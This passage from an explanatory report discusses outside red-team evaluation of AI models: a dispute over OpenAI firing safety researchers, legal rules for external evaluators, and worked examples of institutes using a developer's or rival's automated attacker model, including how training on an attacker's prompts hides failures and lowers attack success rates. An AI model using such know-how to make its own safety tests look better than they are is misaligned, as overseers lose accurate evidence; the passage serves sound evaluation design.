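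OpenAI rejects this account. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They described a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had discussed in their public letter, and said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the *Wall Street Journal* had earlier cited unnamed sources who alleged that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

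OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals can affect evaluations, because employees who don't know what they're allowed to share may tell outsiders less. Outside testers depend on staff for facts they can't learn from the target's replies, such as whether the developer trained it on a particular attacker's prompts. Without knowing that, they will find a low attack success rate hard to interpret. Apollo's later agreement also prevents it from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

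### Legal requirements

NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required developers to use outside evaluators, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends it. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires independent assessment in some cases, but companies choose whether to sign the code. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, but an auditor can check a company's procedures without attacking its models. A legal duty to hire an evaluator would not solve the problems of budget, access and publication unless it covered them. Kokotajlo wants the law to specify how extensive the evaluations must be.

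### An outside evaluator with the developer's attacker

Suppose an institute pays its own staff, has no ties to the developer and can publish what it likes. The developer lends it a trained attacker far stronger than anything the institute could build. This is consistent with the letter's promise to give evaluators the same tools as the company's employees.

Whether the loan helps depends on how the developer has already used the attacker. In the earlier example, training on the attacker's prompts left the target with 43 of its 100 failures, and the same attacker could find only three of them. If the institute had a weaker attacker that could find 30% of any remaining failures, it would find about 13 of the 43, and the two attackers together would find about 15. If the target had never been trained on the stronger attacker's prompts, that attacker would find 60 of the 100 failures and the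 institute's own would find 30. The institute should therefore ask about the target's training before deciding which attacker gets most of the budget.

Where the attacker runs also affects whether the test stays private and consistent. SecureBio keeps some of its test questions private and checks whether models do better on the questions others have seen. If the institute ran a borrowed attacker on the developer's computers, it would have to send its private goals there, and the developer could see every prompt. The developer could also update or withdraw the attacker partway through the test. Running a fixed copy on the institute's own machines would prevent these problems, but a developer may refuse to release such a powerful tool.

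The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists confirming a developer's claims and adding an independent method among the purposes of outside assessments. A borrowed attacker is well suited to confirming claims, because the institute can rerun the developer's test, check the scoring for errors and publish results that the developer left out. It adds little independence of method, because the institute's test would also miss any attack that the borrowed model never tries. A report that called this independent testing without naming the lender would give readers too much confidence in a low attack success rate.

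### A rival's model on donated credits

Suppose the institute tests one company's model with a competitor's attacker, and the competitor provides the tokens free. Such gifts can be large. In March 2026, someone stole a key to METR's account with a developer that METR didn't name and used about $600,000 worth of free credits in three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. At the prices in the earlier example, that sum would pay for the attacker's side of almost 400,000 conversations of 20 turns.

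The institute might choose an attacker because its tokens are free. With $5,000 in cash, it could pay for both sides of about 1,960 of those conversations. If the competitor's credits covered the attacker, the same cash would pay for the target's side of about 4,850. The institute might reasonably choose to run two and a half times as many conversations rather than use an attacker that suited the target better. But the competitor's safeguards might stop its attacker from writing tests on some subjects.

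AEF-1's clause on control wouldn't forbid the gift, since the donor isn't the developer under test. The letter's rule on payment wouldn't forbid it either, provided the credits didn't depend on the findings. But the donor gains if the target looks unsafe. This does little to discredit a confirmed failure, because anyone with the transcript can see what the target did. It matters more when the institute chooses goals and writes the final report, because an institute that relies on the credits might concentrate on the weaknesses of the donor's competitor.

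The conflict of interest is worse when the institute also tests the donor's model. The attacker is then related to one target but not the other, and the donor could stop giving credits after a harsh report. The institute can reduce both problems by fixing the goals and number of conversations for each target in advance, and by paying for a second attacker, from a third company, on a sample of the goals. If the two attackers rank the targets differently, the institute can't publish the donated attacker's ranking as a finding about the models alone. It should also publish the value of the credits and keep an open-weight attacker ready, so that the donor can't stop the test by withdrawing the credits.
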